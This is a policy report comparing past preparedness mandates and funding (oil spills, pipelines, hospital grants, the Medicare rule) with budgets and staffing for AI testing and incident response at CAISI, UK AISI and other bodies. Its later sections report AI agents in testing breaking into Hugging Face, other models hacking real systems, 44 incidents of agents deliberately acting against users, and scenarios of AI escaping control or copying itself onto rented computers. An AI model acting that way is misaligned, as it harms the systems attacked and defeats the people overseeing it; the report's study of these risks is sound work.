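The tax has been less reliable than the duty to prepare. The IRS confirmed that it expired again on December 31, 2025. The Tax Adviser lists earlier lapses in 1994 and 2018, and Congress took 12 years to revive the tax after the first of these. Companies must keep their contractors whether or not the tax is in force. The fund can also survive a long gap, since its 2024 balance equals about 19 years of average receipts. Argus Media reported during an earlier lapse that the fund covered spills from cargo ships, whose owners did not pay the tax, and that oil from oil sands was exempt.

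Deepwater Horizon showed that a regulator can approve a response plan that falls far short in practice. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. The federal Minerals Management Service had approved BP's response plan. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the disaster, BP had claimed its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, several times more than the well released on any day. Government scientists later estimated that skimmers collected about 3 percent of the oil, or roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole spill, less than a third of what BP had claimed for a single day.

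BP derived the figure from a formula that regulators accepted, which took the rated pumping speed of each skimmer and cut it by 80 percent to allow for bad conditions. The formula did not account for how thinly the oil would spread or how long a boat would spend looking for it. Much of the oil also dispersed underwater, where skimmers could not reach it. Other parts of the plan were careless. It listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live in the Gulf, and named as a contact a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. At a hearing in June 2010, members of Congress pointed out that other large oil companies had also included walruses in their Gulf plans.

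The plan's biggest gap was the lack of equipment to cap a leaking well a mile underwater. Nobody had any ready, so engineers had to build and adapt it while the oil flowed. In November 2010 the Interior Department began requiring companies to show that they had access to such equipment before drilling in deep water. By then ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had announced a shared $1 billion containment system.

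The 1990 Act still helped in 2010. Contractors had boats in the area within a day or so, and without the Act there would probably have been fewer of them. Large tanker spills in American waters also became much rarer after 1990, but the Act also phased in double hulls and raised liability, so response planning explains only part of the decline, and perhaps only a small part. Companies also have to run regular drills, and the Coast Guard can call one without warning. These drills test whether a crew can deploy the equipment it has, but they are less effective at revealing that all the crews have the wrong equipment.

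### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for the security of American pipelines. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines, under which operators were supposed to identify their critical facilities, protect them and let TSA staff review the arrangements.

This was public funding without a mandate, and there was very little of it. GAO found that the number of reviews had varied widely from year to year, which TSA blamed on a lack of staff. The pipeline branch had the equivalent of 14 full-time employees in fiscal 2012 and 2013, one in 2014, and six from 2015 to 2018, according to later GAO testimony. GAO added that TSA had no long-term staffing plan. Divided among six people, the 100 most important pipeline systems alone would have come to about 17 each.

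The guidelines had problems that more staff might not have solved. HSToday's *GAO Significant Weaknesses in TSA's Pipeline Security Management* reported that operators of at least 34 of those 100 systems told TSA they had no critical facilities. GAO thought unclear criteria might partly explain this. Operators also had a reason to read the criteria narrowly, since listing a facility meant more work.

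The Department of Homeland Security accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations but disputed the phrase "significant weaknesses", according to E&E News' *TSA’s oversight isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. A gas industry group also objected, arguing in Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls for reforms in TSA’s pipeline security program* (2018) that flexible guidelines let companies respond to new threats faster than fixed rules would.

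In May 2021 criminals broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company shut down a 5,500-mile pipeline that carried nearly half the East Coast's fuel, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the Southeast. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, part of which the government later recovered. At hearings the next month, members of Congress asked why Colonial had spent more than a year putting off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity. The chief executive blamed the pandemic and an office move, and said the review was due in July. An earlier review might not have found the old account.

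TSA issued its first binding directive before the end of May. Operators of the most important pipelines had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, name a coordinator the government could reach at any time, and compare their practices with previously voluntary guidelines. In July, a second directive ordered specific security measures by set deadlines. Operators complained that some of these measures suited office computers better than the equipment that controls a pipeline, where a forced software update can stop the flow.

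TSA accepted many of these objections. In 2022 it extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours, and that July it replaced most of the specific measures with required results, such as keeping an intruder in the office network from reaching the pipeline controls. Each operator now proposes its own plan for achieving these results and must follow it once TSA approves it. Since 2023 operators have also had to test parts of their incident response plans every year. The industry was right that fixed instructions work badly for cybersecurity, but TSA was able to make the rules more flexible while keeping them mandatory.

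The directives last only a year at a time, and in November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule. Operators pay for their own compliance, while TSA's reviewers still depend on annual appropriations. If TSA had had only one reviewer, it could have done little with the new powers. *House Report 117-85* describes a 2021 bill that would have given TSA a pipeline security division with set tasks and required a plan to keep it properly staffed. Outsiders can't easily tell how much safer pipelines have become, because operators' security plans and TSA's findings are mostly confidential.

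### Hospital grants since 2002

Hospitals are the closest of these cases to AI incident response, because for 15 years federal policy relied mainly on grants and then added a mandate. Toner (2017), in *Healthcare Preparedness*, explains why hospitals do too little on their own. An executive with a million dollars can spend it on preparations the hospital may never need, or on a car park that will bring in revenue straight away. Any one hospital will probably not face a disaster in the next five years, so executives tend to choose the car park.

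The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001 led the federal government to fund hospital preparedness through what is now called the Hospital Preparedness Program, which sends grants through state health departments. The program has paid for decontamination supplies, the salaries of regional coordinators, and radios that work across hospitals and ambulance services, according to E&E News' *Hospitals use this program to evacuate in disasters*. More recently, the money has supported health care coalitions, in which hospitals, ambulance services and public agencies plan together.

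| Fiscal year | Regular federal funding for hospital readiness |
|---|---|
| 2002 | about $135 million |
| 2003 | $515 million |
| 2013 | about $332 million |
| 2020 | $275.5 million |
| 2023 | $305 million |
| 2026 | $307 million |
| 2027 (president's request) | $30 million |

The 2002 figure follows from ScienceBlog's *HHS Bioterrorism Preparedness Funding Proposal Includes $518 Million For Hospitals*, which described the next year's request as a rise of 284 percent. The 2013 figure comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and counts only grants, while some later figures include related programmes, so small changes in the table may not reflect real changes in funding. The long decline is real, and Trust for America's Health (2023), which campaigns for more public health funding, put it at 62 percent after inflation between 2003 and 2023. Funding in 2003 came to about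 $100,000 for each of the country's roughly 5,000 hospitals, and the 2026 grants alone come to less than $50,000 per hospital.

Emergencies bring temporary extra funding. HHS offered $194.5 million for Ebola preparations in February 2015, according to ENEWSPF's *Further progress in providing emergency funding for states and health facilities* (2015). In 2020 the government added $526 million for COVID-19, nearly twice that year's regular funding, according to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs the programme. Barnett, Knieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, argue that such sums raise readiness briefly and that hospitals then lose most of the gain. A hospital can use one-off money to buy masks, which expire, but cannot easily use it to employ an emergency planner.

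The programme also had little power over hospitals. By 2020 about 85 percent of them belonged to a coalition, but Barnett and colleagues could not tell how many did more than attend meetings, and health departments had no power to make them do more. Toner nevertheless attributes much of the progress since 2001 to federal programmes and to stricter standards from the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most hospitals. Those standards came out early in 2001, before the attacks and the grants, so federal money cannot explain all of the improvement, even in the early years. No one knows how much the grants displaced hospitals' own spending on preparedness, which Toner notes is hard to identify and track.

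The administration asked Congress to end the programme's $240 million in grants for fiscal 2027 (ASPR, *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, 2026). It had made the same request the year before, calling the programme "wasteful and unfocused", but Congress kept the full amount. The administration argues that states can do the work better, with help from a separate federal grant to health departments (Becker's ASC, *Trump's 2027 budget*). In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee recommended cutting funding by $237 million, to $70 million (EIN Presswire, *Appropriations bill for FY 2027 advanced by House committee*). Those two figures add up to the $307 million in the table, which covers more than the grants to coalitions, so the grants might get less than $70 million.

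### The 2016 Medicare rule

During Hurricanes Katrina in 2005 and Sandy in 2012, some hospitals and nursing homes could not cope without power or could not evacuate. In September 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, made emergency preparedness a condition of taking part in them. Few hospitals or nursing homes could survive without the patients these programmes cover. According to *The Need to Incorporate Post-Acute Care Entities Into the National Disaster Medical System*, a facility must assess its risks and write an emergency plan, have procedures for carrying it out, plan its communications with local authorities, and train and test its staff.

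The rule came with no money, and Toner called it an unfunded mandate but good for preparedness. He wanted the hospital grants to rise by half, to $375 million, because many clinics and nursing homes would now seek help. The grants did not rise by nearly that much.

Some evidence separates the rule's effect from that of the grants. *Emergency Preparedness CoP Calls for Review, Upgrading Plans* (2017) reported that some hospitals were finding their existing plans inadequate for the new rule, even though the grants had been running since 2002. The best evidence is HHS OIG's *Selected Health Care Coalitions Increased Involvement in Whole Community Preparedness*, for which investigators interviewed 20 coalitions and found that nearly all had gained members since 2017. Most said the main reason was that new kinds of organisation wanted to meet the Medicare conditions. Years of free planning help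 had not attracted some of these organisations, such as dialysis centres.

The investigators chose the 20 coalitions deliberately, so the sample may not be typical, and they relied largely on what the coalitions told them. The grant programme also changed its own membership rules in 2017, which makes the two effects harder to separate. But the national association of local health departments also said that long-term care and dialysis centres had started to join in planning after the rule, according to PA Times' *Revisions to CMS Emergency Preparedness Rule Could Hinder Developing Collaboration*.

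Even if the coalitions were right about their new members, the rule relied on federal grants, which had already paid to set up the coalitions that facilities joined. The new members then took up staff time that coalitions had meant for other priorities, so the rule increased demand on the grants without adding funding. If Congress ends the grants, facilities will still have to prepare, but many will have less help.

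*Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* (Festa, Alexovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied 56,825 residents of 920 nursing homes in the path of Hurricane Ian in 2022. Nearly a quarter of the homes had gone more than 16 months without a federal safety inspection, which covers emergency preparedness. Their residents were about 12 percent more likely to be hospitalized in the month after the storm than residents of recently inspected homes, after adjusting for differences between the homes and their residents. There was no detectable difference in deaths. Among the inspected homes, those that had broken at least one rule did no worse than those that had broken none.

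Homes may prepare because an inspector is coming, or inspectors may give useful advice, while the list of violations may mostly record minor faults. The uncertainty range for the hospital figure is 1 to 24 percent, so the effect could be tiny. Homes in areas with overstretched inspectors may also have had other disadvantages that the adjustment missed. Still, a clean inspection record did not predict how residents would fare, which is worrying for any scheme that relies on such records.

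The inspections help explain this. According to HHS OIG's *State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness*, CMS tells inspectors more about which documents to collect than about how to judge their contents, and a quarter of state agencies said new inspectors usually knew little about emergencies. An April 2026 HHS OIG audit, *Most Nursing Homes Throughout the United States Do Not Have Adequate...*, found faults in the emergency power systems of 72 out of 100 homes, more than eight years after the rule took full effect.

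Most hospitals answer to private accreditors instead of government inspectors, which slowed CMS's checks on their preparedness during COVID-19. In February 2019 CMS had told all hospitals to plan for new infectious diseases, but because of the accreditors' inspection cycle, it could not confirm until 2022 that all of them had done so. During the pandemic, CMS asked the accreditors to carry out special inspections at about 4,200 hospitals. It could not require these inspections, and the accreditors carried out none, according to HHS OIG's *CMS's Controls Related to Hospital Preparedness for an Emerging Infectious Disease*. State inspectors had reached only about 13 percent of those hospitals by August 2020. The hospitals were legally required to be prepared, but CMS could not find out in time whether they were. A later audit, HHS OIG's *CMS Should Take Additional Actions To Help Hospitals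 Prepare*, found gaps in inspectors' training, which CMS had addressed by July 2026.

CMS has relaxed the rule. CMS (2018) proposed simpler requirements so that staff could spend more time on patients, and the American Hospital Association supported changes because of the cost. The final 2019 rule let most facilities review their plans every two years instead of every year, and halved the number of exercises for outpatient clinics. CMS's *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers* (2026) estimates that the remaining paperwork takes about 1.2 million hours a year. The nursing home findings suggest that cutting paperwork may do little harm, but cutting exercises seems a worse trade-off.

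### Mandates that follow disasters

All four mandates came after a disaster, which makes their effects hard to isolate, because companies usually make some changes after a disaster without being required to. In December 1979, before the NRC had finished its emergency planning rule, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Some of the improvement after Three Mile Island would therefore have happened without the rule, but nobody can say how much, because there is no comparable industry that had the accident but not the rule. The effects of California's wildfire codes are easier to judge because similar homes were not subject to them.

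Very bad accidents are also rare, so we would expect a decade without one after a new law even if the law did nothing. Sectors chosen because they have mandates will naturally look like ones where voluntary arrangements failed, because an industry that prepared well by choice may never have had the disaster that would have drawn Congress's attention.

Case histories are better evidence of how a particular arrangement can fail than of how often it does. Colonial's postponed review shows that a company may put off a voluntary test for reasons unrelated to hiding a fault, but not how often companies do this. Disasters also do not always produce mandates. Hospitals got money after the anthrax attacks, but 15 years passed before they got a federal rule covering all kinds of emergency.

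Another problem with the delay is that lawmakers tend to write rules for the disaster they have just seen. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act with a tanker spill in mind, but the Deepwater Horizon spill 20 years later came from a well. If an AI-assisted attack on hospitals led to the first broad American law on AI incident response, the law might require hospitals to keep good backups but leave nobody responsible for shutting down a model that had copied itself onto rented computers.

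## Public budgets and staff for AI evaluation and incident response

The United States has no broad federal law requiring AI testing or incident response, so both depend heavily on annual budgets and developers' goodwill. Testing budgets are small and fairly easy to count. Money for incident response is harder to trace because most of it goes into general cybersecurity and emergency planning.

### CAISI's budget

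FedScoop reported that CAISI's appropriation was $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. Its $10 million loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their computer systems. Agencies usually have to repay the fund in full over five years. By November 2025, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had received almost 60 percent of the money and repaid 20 percent. Egan and colleagues couldn't determine whether the repayments came out of CAISI's own appropriation. If they did, repayments would take an average of $2 million a year from CAISI's $10 million budget.

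The president requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal 2027. About $11 million would keep it running, and the other $16 million would pay for faster testing of new models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad. The administration wrote this request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities prompted a hurried response in Washington.

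Congress had not settled the Commerce Department's funding when the fiscal year began on October 1. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill to fund the department, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on November 12. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the Energy Department is running at fiscal 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. The Commerce Department is presumably in the same position, which would leave CAISI at $10 million. The House bill to give CAISI a basis in law would authorise money but not appropriate it, and a House budget ceiling limited the amount to $20 million a year.

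This uncertainty makes hiring harder. A centre that may have $10 million or $27 million next year can't safely offer permanent jobs that depend on the larger sum, and the researchers it wants have other offers.

### Leadership and independence

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

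In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Stopping publication did not reduce CAISI's budget, but the public gets less for the money, because a hospital choosing an AI system cannot use unpublished test results and other researchers cannot check them for mistakes.

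CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

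Some people outside the government think this could bring CAISI more influence and money. It had little of either when the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so they may be right. Critics worry that officials will soften findings that embarrass the administration or the AI industry, which would be very hard for outsiders to notice without public reports.

### What a larger CAISI would cost

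The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has made the most detailed estimate of CAISI's needs. IFP estimated how many people the centre would need for each task it was given in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It consulted AI evaluation organisations and looked at staffing at UK AISI. It put the annual cost at $26 million for a "limited" centre and $84 million for an "equipped" one that could do all the tasks.

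The limited centre could write baseline standards and test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would do little work with the intelligence agencies and would have no staff to incorporate AI incidents into industry standards. The $27 million request would pay for roughly this version.

The equipped centre's budget breaks down as follows.

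| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff | about $12.7 million |
| Other overhead | about $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | about $7.1 million |
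| Computing | about $5.7 million |
| Total | $84 million |

IFP gives the total and the first four amounts. The other four follow from its percentages. Overhead is 10 percent of staff costs, contracts are 10 percent of staff costs and overhead combined, and computing is 8 percent of that same sum.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the number of staff and their pay. IFP assumes that everyone earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Multiplying this by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs gives about $350,000 per person. At that cost, the $84 million would employ about 185 people.

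Some of these assumptions probably make the total too high. With IFP's ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, support staff would cost $5 million to $9 million instead of $12.7 million, which would reduce the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The 1.8 multiplier is based on NIST's running costs, so the extra 10 percent for overhead may count some costs twice. Administrators would also earn less than $195,200.

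Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. If CAISI had to spend an average of $450,000 per person to compete with AI companies, 185 people would cost about $18 million more. IFP sets the computing budget as a share of payroll, though the real cost depends on how many models CAISI tests and how long each test runs. IFP also expects that the people who build a set of tests could then move to other work because the tests would last many years before needing major changes, but AI models have been outgrowing tests much faster than that.

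CAISI could save money by sharing work with the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which have their own experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and could help develop tests in those areas. That would reduce CAISI's budget, but not necessarily the government's total spending.

Egan and colleagues earlier estimated a budget of $59.2 million, including 100 staff at $342,000 each, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. Their cost per person is almost the same as IFP's, so the two teams disagree mainly about how many people the centre needs and how much work it should give to outsiders. Both think tanks want a stronger CAISI, but their estimates differ by $25 million. Even the lower estimate is about six times the current appropriation.

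Neither estimate shows that the last million dollars would be worth spending, because both start from a list of tasks and add up the cost. IFP comes closest when it calls testing for hidden backdoors in models and attacks on their safeguards an open research problem, on which many more people could work before the returns diminished. It also argues that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does, but this is less convincing because a model isn't more expensive to test in a country with a larger government.

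### The British institute's money and results

UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is 5.9 times CAISI's funding if half of the loan is included and 8.9 times the appropriation alone. The Associated Press slightly understates the gap with its figure of "one-eighth", perhaps because it used a different exchange rate or an older budget.

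Mint's *AI oversight* says the institute received £240 million in 2025. This is probably several years of the same £66 million annual funding, since it would last just over three and a half years at that rate. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spent that over three years, its annual budget would rise to about £106 million.

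UK AISI's budget doesn't include its priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, most of which serves other researchers, while CAISI would have to buy much of its computing.

DSIT, the government department that runs the institute, reports in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models by the spring of 2026. The institute recruits well despite paying less than industry. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running AI evaluations, which other governments' institutes, including the American one, now use. In published research, it found that recent models with public weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

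The best evidence that UK AISI's tests are useful comes from the developers. OpenAI's safety report for the release of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for the release of Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found. Transformer noted that neither report credited CAISI with any. Developers have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so these credits are more convincing than a government's account of its own success.

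They are weaker evidence of how the two institutes compare. CAISI may have found flaws that the developers kept confidential, especially if the tests used classified information. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with a fraction of the British institute's funding, but one model can go through several evaluations, so this figure can't be compared with the British count of 30 models.

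UK AISI did all this without the power to order developers to cooperate. It is the strongest example of public money producing good safety evaluation without a mandate. Its funding has also lasted, although no developer or law guarantees it. The institute began under a Conservative prime minister in 2023 and grew after Labour took power in 2024.

### What British access depends on

A developer that lets UK AISI test a model gets skilled testers free of charge and can fix flaws before criminals find them. That is a good reason to cooperate as long as the tests lead to fixes and not to long delays. The developers' reports show them accepting this kind of help, but not what they would do if the institute advised them not to release a model at all.

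Access also depends on the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished reviewing them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the institute acknowledged in a letter that month that nobody outside the US had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

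Britain regained access to the models after weeks of talks between its government, the US government and the developers, including a gathering in Scotland hosted by the King, according to the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Afterwards the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident of being able to test the latest models. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he conceded a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

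A larger budget would not have prevented the interruption, because UK AISI already had the money and staff to run the tests. A British law might not have prevented it either. Parliament could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, but if the US government objected, the company could leave Britain out of the launch. A mandate would help the institute much more when a developer is reluctant to allow testing than when the American president is.

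Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to put more effort into work that doesn't require early access. For example, it could develop Inspect into an industry standard, help set requirements that private testing firms must meet to win government contracts, and research ways to verify what AI agents have done. This would protect some of the value of its staff if access ended again, but it couldn't replace finding a flaw before release.

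### Whether a larger CAISI would do as well

CAISI has a large advantage over its British counterpart because the leading developers are American. No foreign government can easily tell them not to cooperate with it, and they want federal contracts and good relations with Washington. The companies seem to have gone along with the September request, which suggests that the US government can change whom developers give their models to without a law.

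But that influence belongs to the White House, and CAISI can use it only when the president's staff want it to. Developers have less reason to spend time on a centre whose findings may not affect anything. UK AISI is better connected within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the country's cybersecurity agency and several regulators.

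CAISI's weak results in the developers' reports could therefore come from a lack of money, a lack of political support or both, and comparing two countries can't separate these causes. More money would almost certainly help with the technical work, because CAISI already has excellent people but only about a third as many staff. It would help less with the firing of a director or the ban on publishing. A statute could protect the centre from some actions of this kind, as one protected FEMA's grants in court, without placing any duty on developers.

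### Other governments' institutes

The European Commission's AI Office is harder to compare with the British and American centres. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them wrote guidance or promoted European AI instead of testing models. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of contracts for technical help with AI safety. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the office has legal powers over the developers of the most capable models, so its testing is more likely to be limited by staff and expertise than by access to models.

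About ten other countries have set up institutes similar to Britain's, but the ones with published budgets are small. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years when it launched in 2024. That is about US$7 million a year, enough to employ 20 people at IFP's cost per person if it spent nothing on grants or computing. Australia committed A$29.9 million to a new institute in late 2025. Institutes this small can't test every major model in depth, so it makes sense for them to specialise and use tools like Inspect.

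As of August 2026, the World Internet Conference had found a similar pattern in the 24 countries it assessed. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions and organisation but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking whether developers complied with rules. For incident response, the clearest gaps were in sharing reports, learning from past incidents and holding exercises with other countries. Opening an office is apparently easier than staffing it with people who can test a model or investigate a failure.

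### Who would respond to an AI incident

Responsibility in the United States is spread across several agencies. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has playbooks for other agencies on fixing vulnerabilities under attack and containing intrusions. The AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to these playbooks, with CAISI's help, but the plan had no legal force. In October 2026 the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy, but it is unclear whether this settles who would lead in an emergency.

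The playbooks are a sensible start because many AI incidents will look like ordinary cyberattacks. If criminals use an AI model to break into a federal agency, the agency still has to shut them out and restore its systems. The playbooks are less useful when an AI model is running on computers rented from several companies, because the government's first problem may be that it lacks the authority to have those computers switched off. CISA also needs to understand the models involved, but IFP notes that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release.

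The two exercises that CISA ran in 2024 are the main AI-specific exercises on record in the United States. The first included the FBI, the National Security Agency, intelligence officials and AI companies, with observers from four allied countries. A discussion like this can usefully teach participants whom to call, but it doesn't test whether anyone can contain a model.

The Action Plan also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, power companies and other operators would report AI-enabled attacks to it, and it would warn the others so that they could fix the same weakness. Similar centres already exist for particular industries, and membership is voluntary. In 2026 IFP still described the AI-ISAC as yet to be established, and thought a limited CAISI could do very little to help. Egan and colleagues want AI companies to join too, since these companies may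 see an attack first.

Voluntary sharing depends partly on legal protection, because a company may fear that a report will be used against it in a lawsuit. The main American law providing this protection lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. A sharing centre can therefore need legislation to work properly even if joining is voluntary.

The US has also lost its main body for learning from serious cyber incidents. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of up to 20 officials and company experts. In its report on the 2023 breach of government email accounts by Chinese hackers, who got in through Microsoft's systems, the board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025 and said it would reconstitute the board later.

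The board had completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time, and it couldn't compel companies to give evidence. When it investigated Chinese intrusions into American phone networks, some companies became reluctant to share information. Egan and colleagues propose an AI version with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. Full-time members would speed up the work, but only the legal power would help when a company refused to give evidence.

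In Britain, the Cabinet Office leads a National Capabilities Assessment that examines 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies of any kind. In 2026, outside critics red-teamed its conclusions for the first time. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no government body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require. The national risk register treats AI as a long-term trend that makes other risks worse, not as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

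The British government has started to fill this gap. In October 2026 Narayan announced that it would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and help the people affected. The government's vulnerability-monitoring service has also cut the time public bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, which would help against attacks by AI systems or people.

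In the European Union, the AI Office oversees the most capable general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems. A separate network of national officials coordinates the response to large cyberattacks, and the EU's cybersecurity agency runs a major exercise for it every two years. As in the United States, most of these arrangements exist for cyber incidents, and an AI incident that didn't look like one could end up with no body taking responsibility for it.

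### The 2026 capability-planning pilot

Nobody has a figure for the cost of AI incident response that is comparable to IFP's $84 million. The closest work is a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, published in August 2026, which tried to list the capabilities a government would need. A volunteer-style research taskforce carried out this small project without direct funding, and its results are only illustrative.

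The team considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, a group using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios they found most likely, they varied the answers to three yes-or-no questions for each kind, including whether somebody intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. This produced 28 scenarios.

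They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action (such as "contain") with a target (such as "computing power"). For each scenario, a rater judged whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scored how much it would help and how much harm it might do to others.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. Almost all of the 13 had to be prepared in advance. Governments could improvise less if an AI system escaped control than in biological and cyber emergencies, for which they already have laboratories, health agencies and cyber teams.

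A government can use the same ratings to rank the capabilities by whatever rule suits its aims. Most of the rules the team tried gave nearly the same order, with coordination within government and with other countries at the top because it would help in nearly every scenario. When the team counted only actions that could change the course of a crisis, coordination within government fell almost to the bottom, and the ability to stop people from using a model rose to the top. A government that prepared only by improving coordination might therefore be somewhat better prepared for nearly every crisis but unable to end the worst ones.

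These rankings could easily change with more raters, because scores for events that have never happened are informed guesses. The pilot also assumed a generally competent government and did not examine what any real country can do, so it can't show how far the US or Britain falls short. A country could use the same list to assess itself.

Its most practical suggestions would cost very little, so a small budget is a weak reason for not following them. A government could name in advance the agency that would lead in each kind of crisis, and check that officials know whom to call at AI developers, cloud companies and allied governments.

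## Voluntary safety work by AI developers and the incidents of 2026

Public institutes do part of the testing, but AI developers also test their own models and let some outsiders examine them, mostly without a law requiring it. These voluntary arrangements came under pressure twice in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos in the spring and when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company in July.

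### The case that private incentives are enough

Developers have commercial reasons to test their models. A company needs to know what a model can do before choosing safeguards, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this as the purpose of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. Testing also helps a company find faults before customers do, and a record of careful testing could help it defend against a lawsuit.

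Reputation matters too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, AI industry executives pressed OpenAI for details. OpenAI promised to publish a full report three days after admitting its part, according to Fortune (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

Several developers also accept outside testers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The non-profit evaluator METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Four of these companies supplied their most capable internal models and much confidential information for a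 report that METR published that May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the result, a list of 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Participation was voluntary and the findings were unflattering, so the companies were not cooperating only for publicity.

The best single piece of evidence for this view came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model. Internal tests of alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend, had found that it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and by doing so it gave up or postponed income from a nearly finished product in a very competitive market.

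The decision does not show what market incentives would achieve alone. It came two months after the Hugging Face attack, while state prosecutors were investigating OpenAI, so fear of legal trouble may have contributed. OpenAI also wrote the standard and judged the result, and outsiders can't tell how close earlier models came to failing. The delay was fairly short. As Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

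### What private testing costs

Few figures on AI developers' safety work are public. OpenAI has promised to spend "significantly more" on computing to monitor its models but has not given an amount.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack, gives one of the few firm cost figures. Three researchers used about $400,000 of computing during six days at OpenAI's offices and in their other work on the case. OpenAI provided it as free credits for its own models. Buying that much computing for one investigation would have taken 4 percent of CAISI's annual appropriation.

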